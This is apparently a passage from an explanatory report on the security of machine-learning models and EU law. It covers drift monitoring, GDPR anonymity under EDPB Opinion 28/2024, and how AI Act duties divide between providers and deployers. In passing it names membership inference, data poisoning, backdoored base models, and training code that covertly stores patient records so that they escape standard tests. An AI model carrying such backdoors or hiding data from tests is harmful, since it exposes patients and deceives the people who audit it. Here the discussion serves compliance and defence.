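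Drift monitors work in two main ways. Some track a detector's mistakes, which requires correct labels. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that these labels usually arrive late for malware. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before rescanning the files that every antivirus product had missed. Other monitors compare new inputs with the training data and need no labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses this method to detect changes in malware. These monitors can reveal unfamiliar traffic, but not an attack that closely imitates normal traffic. They may also raise an alarm over a harmless software update.

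Saad and colleagues conclude that using an AutoML tool without understanding it is dangerous, and that security experts should work alongside the tools. Much of that work doesn't require knowledge of machine learning. An analyst who handles incidents knows when each column gets its value, which connections belong to the same attack, and which features an attacker could quickly change. The analyst can use this knowledge to remove columns and choose the test data before the search starts, but the tool won't prompt the analyst to do so.

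## European law on models whose deployers cannot inspect them

Someone who receives a finished model from another organisation may have no way to check it, unlike a security analyst who builds a detector and can choose its test data. The law then has to determine who is responsible. Suppose the clinic from the first section is in the European Union, trains its model for predicting missed appointments with a cloud service, and gives a copy to a partner hospital. Later, someone uses the model to identify the clinic's patients, or deliberately causes it to make wrong predictions.

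The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act could both apply. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people and puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The clinic is the controller when it trains the model, and the cloud service would normally be its processor, which handles the data on the clinic's instructions. The AI Act covers AI systems and has stricter rules for riskier uses. The GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's main security duties don't start until December 2027.

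### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information, so it doesn't restrict the clinic from sharing its model if the model is anonymous. If the model isn't anonymous, giving the hospital a copy also gives it patients' data.

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it is not, because a model's parameters can retain information about the people in its training data. National authorities have to judge each model separately. For a model to be anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

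1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The authority has to consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. What is reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, what else an attacker might know, and who can access the model. A public model may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The clinic's model is somewhere in between, because the hospital has the file and the clinic must also allow for people who might obtain it without permission.

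Both risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough. The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant", which makes it hard for the clinic to know in advance whether its model would pass.

Deleting the names from the rows stored in a nearest-neighbour model would not make the model anonymous if a patient's age, postcode and appointment history still pointed to one person. The opinion covers only models trained on personal data, and a tabular foundation model reads the clinic's rows without training on them. But if the saved model includes those rows, it still contains personal data.

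### The evidence a controller should keep

A controller that claims its model is anonymous has to be able to support the claim. The EDPB suggests that authorities look for documents such as these:

- any assessment of the risks to the people in the data, and any advice from the organisation's data protection officer;
- the steps taken to reduce the risk of identification, and the kinds of attacker they were meant to stop;
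- the amount of training data compared with the number of parameters;
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the controller told the organisations that deploy the model about the remaining risks.

The tests could include membership inference, attribute inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. Authorities should also consider whether the controller limited overfitting or used differential privacy. The list is optional, and no single item proves that a model is or isn't anonymous.

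The EDPB points out that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested. If the training code had hidden patients' records in the model, as Song and colleagues' code did, the clinic could run a standard membership test, get a reassuring result and file it in good faith even though the model still contained the records.

The clinic can't excuse a lack of evidence by saying it had no means of testing. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the safeguards worked, it may conclude that the clinic has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A small organisation would therefore often do better to treat the model as personal data than to claim it is anonymous. It could then limit who receives the model and make sure it has a legal basis for sharing it. This is safer, but records of clinic visits probably count as health data, which organisations may use only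 under specific exceptions, and the opinion doesn't analyse those exceptions.

### What the hospital must check

If the model still contains personal data, the hospital becomes a controller by deploying it. The EDPB expects the hospital to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The hospital should ask where the data came from, whether they were obtained through a data breach, and whether a court or authority has found that the training broke the law. The assessment should be more thorough when the risk to the clinic's patients is greater.

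The hospital can answer these questions from documents, without inspecting the model. A small organisation can therefore carry out the check, but the check reveals little about security, since a lawfully trained model can still leak data. As a controller, the hospital would have to protect the model from theft and misuse as it would a patient database.

The hospital also has a practical reason to check. An authority that finds the training unlawful can fine the clinic or, where proportionate, order it to delete the model. The hospital might then lose a tool it depends on.

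If the model is anonymous, unlawful training doesn't make the hospital's use of it unlawful. The GDPR still applies to the data the hospital enters about its own patients. But the clinic's assurance alone does not establish that the model is anonymous.

The opinion dates from December 2024, and the related rules have been changing. In April 2025, the EDPB (2025) was preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law interact. A proposal to simplify the EU's rules on data and cybersecurity followed in November 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Either could affect how authorities judge models, so the clinic should ask its national authority about the current position before relying on the opinion.

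### Which models the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's security duties apply only to high-risk systems. The two main kinds are AI in products that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the Annex III uses as being in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in such fields is high-risk.

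A model used only to choose which patients staff remind about an appointment is probably not high-risk. If the hospital used the same predictions to decide which patients could have an appointment, the model might fall under the high-risk category of access to essential services.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the current timetable. It took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

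| Type of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Other systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear how this exemption would apply to an automated pipeline that retrains every month and might replace a decision tree with a neural network without anyone deciding to change the design.

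For a model that isn't high-risk, the Act requires much less. The clinic and the hospital must take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus clarifies that they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The clinic as provider

The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*). The provider is therefore not necessarily the company that supplied the software. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority (Springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*).

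Suppose the clinic gives the hospital its model under the clinic's name, specifically for deciding who gets an appointment, and this use is high-risk. The clinic would then probably be the provider, the hospital the deployer, and the cloud service a third-party tool supplier. The clinic's manager, who can't inspect the model, would then have the heaviest duties.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, part of the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. These categories cover most of the attacks in the earlier sections. For example, membership inference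 is an attack on confidentiality, and a backdoored base model is a poisoned component.

Article 15 doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum success rate for attacks. This flexibility is sensible, because a suitable test for an image classifier may be useless for a spreadsheet model, but it gives the manager little idea of how much protection is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

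The Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and keep their quality management proportionate to their size, but they must still provide the level of protection that the Act requires. A system can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products.

### The hospital as deployer

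The deployer's duties are mostly about using the system properly. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the instructions and assign trained, competent people to oversee the model. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. It must also tell patients that it is using the model to help make decisions about them.

The hospital must monitor the model and, if it has reason to think the model presents a risk, stop using it and inform the clinic and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Those logs could help expose an attacker who sends thousands of queries, although Article 26 doesn't specifically require anyone to look for one.

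Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to search for backdoors, run attacks or examine the training code. This is realistic, since most deployers couldn't do these things, but it means the hospital could carry out all its duties and never notice a backdoor.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The hospital can take over the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* describes three ways this can happen.

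| What the hospital does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | It offers the clinic's model to other hospitals under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | It might do this by retraining the model on different data for different patients |
| Changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk | It uses a model built for reminders to decide who gets an appointment |

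The last of these is the easiest to do by accident, because it needs no change to the software. A receptionist could start turning patients away based on scores meant for sending text messages.

The clinic would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the hospital comply. Under the Omnibus, this means providing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The clinic can avoid these obligations by clearly stating beforehand that nobody is to turn its model into a high-risk system. That protects a small clinic from a partner's decisions, but it could leave the hospital responsible for a model it can't inspect and whose maker doesn't have to help.

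Article 25 also requires a provider and the suppliers of its tools, services or models to agree in writing what information, access and other help the provider will get. The clinic could use this agreement to ask the cloud service for the model's accuracy on its training data, the results of attack tests and a record of how many rows the training used. Since the Omnibus, authorities can fine companies that break this rule or the rules on helping a new provider.

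One important gap is that free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. If the clinic had used an open-source AutoML library, it would have had no right to help from the developers. The exemption is reasonable for volunteers who publish code, but a free library is also one of the more plausible ways to deliver code like Song and colleagues'.

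The other gap concerns companies that the clinic never deals with directly. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a customer who fine-tunes another company's model through a cloud service. The customer has a contract with the cloud service but may have none with the company that built the base model. If that company planted a backdoor, the customer would have to rely on whatever the cloud service knew about it.

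### Should the supplier or the deployer be responsible?

The main argument for putting more duties on suppliers is that they can run tests that their customers can't. A cloud service can see the training code and compare training accuracy with test accuracy. One improvement by the service also protects thousands of customers. When Google added an ownership check to its software for uploading models, every customer who updated was protected without having to understand the flaw.

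The opposing argument is that suppliers don't know how customers will use their products. The same AutoML tool might predict ice-cream sales for one customer and decide who sees a doctor for another. A supplier that had to treat every customer as high-risk would pass the cost on to all of them. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find their duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Some suppliers, such as the operator of a search engine that an AI agent calls, may not know that their service is part of a high-risk system.

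Schnurr wrote the paper for a research centre. Apple and Microsoft, both large suppliers and members of the centre, were among those that supported the project or contributed to it, but they were not responsible for its conclusions. Schnurr agrees that providers need suppliers' help to comply. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies will behave under duties that haven't started yet.

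Each side is right about different risks. The hospital can't be expected to find a backdoor that specialists with access to the full model might miss, so only duties on whoever controls the training are likely to help against backdoors. But a supplier can't tell that a data column is filled in only after the appointment, or that a receptionist is using the scores to turn people away.

The Act divides the work roughly along these lines but leaves much of the detail to contracts. A hospital group might persuade a cloud company to share its test results, while a single clinic will probably have to accept the company's standard terms. Article 25 allows the EU's AI Office to publish template contract terms, which small customers could ask for, but suppliers would not have to use them.
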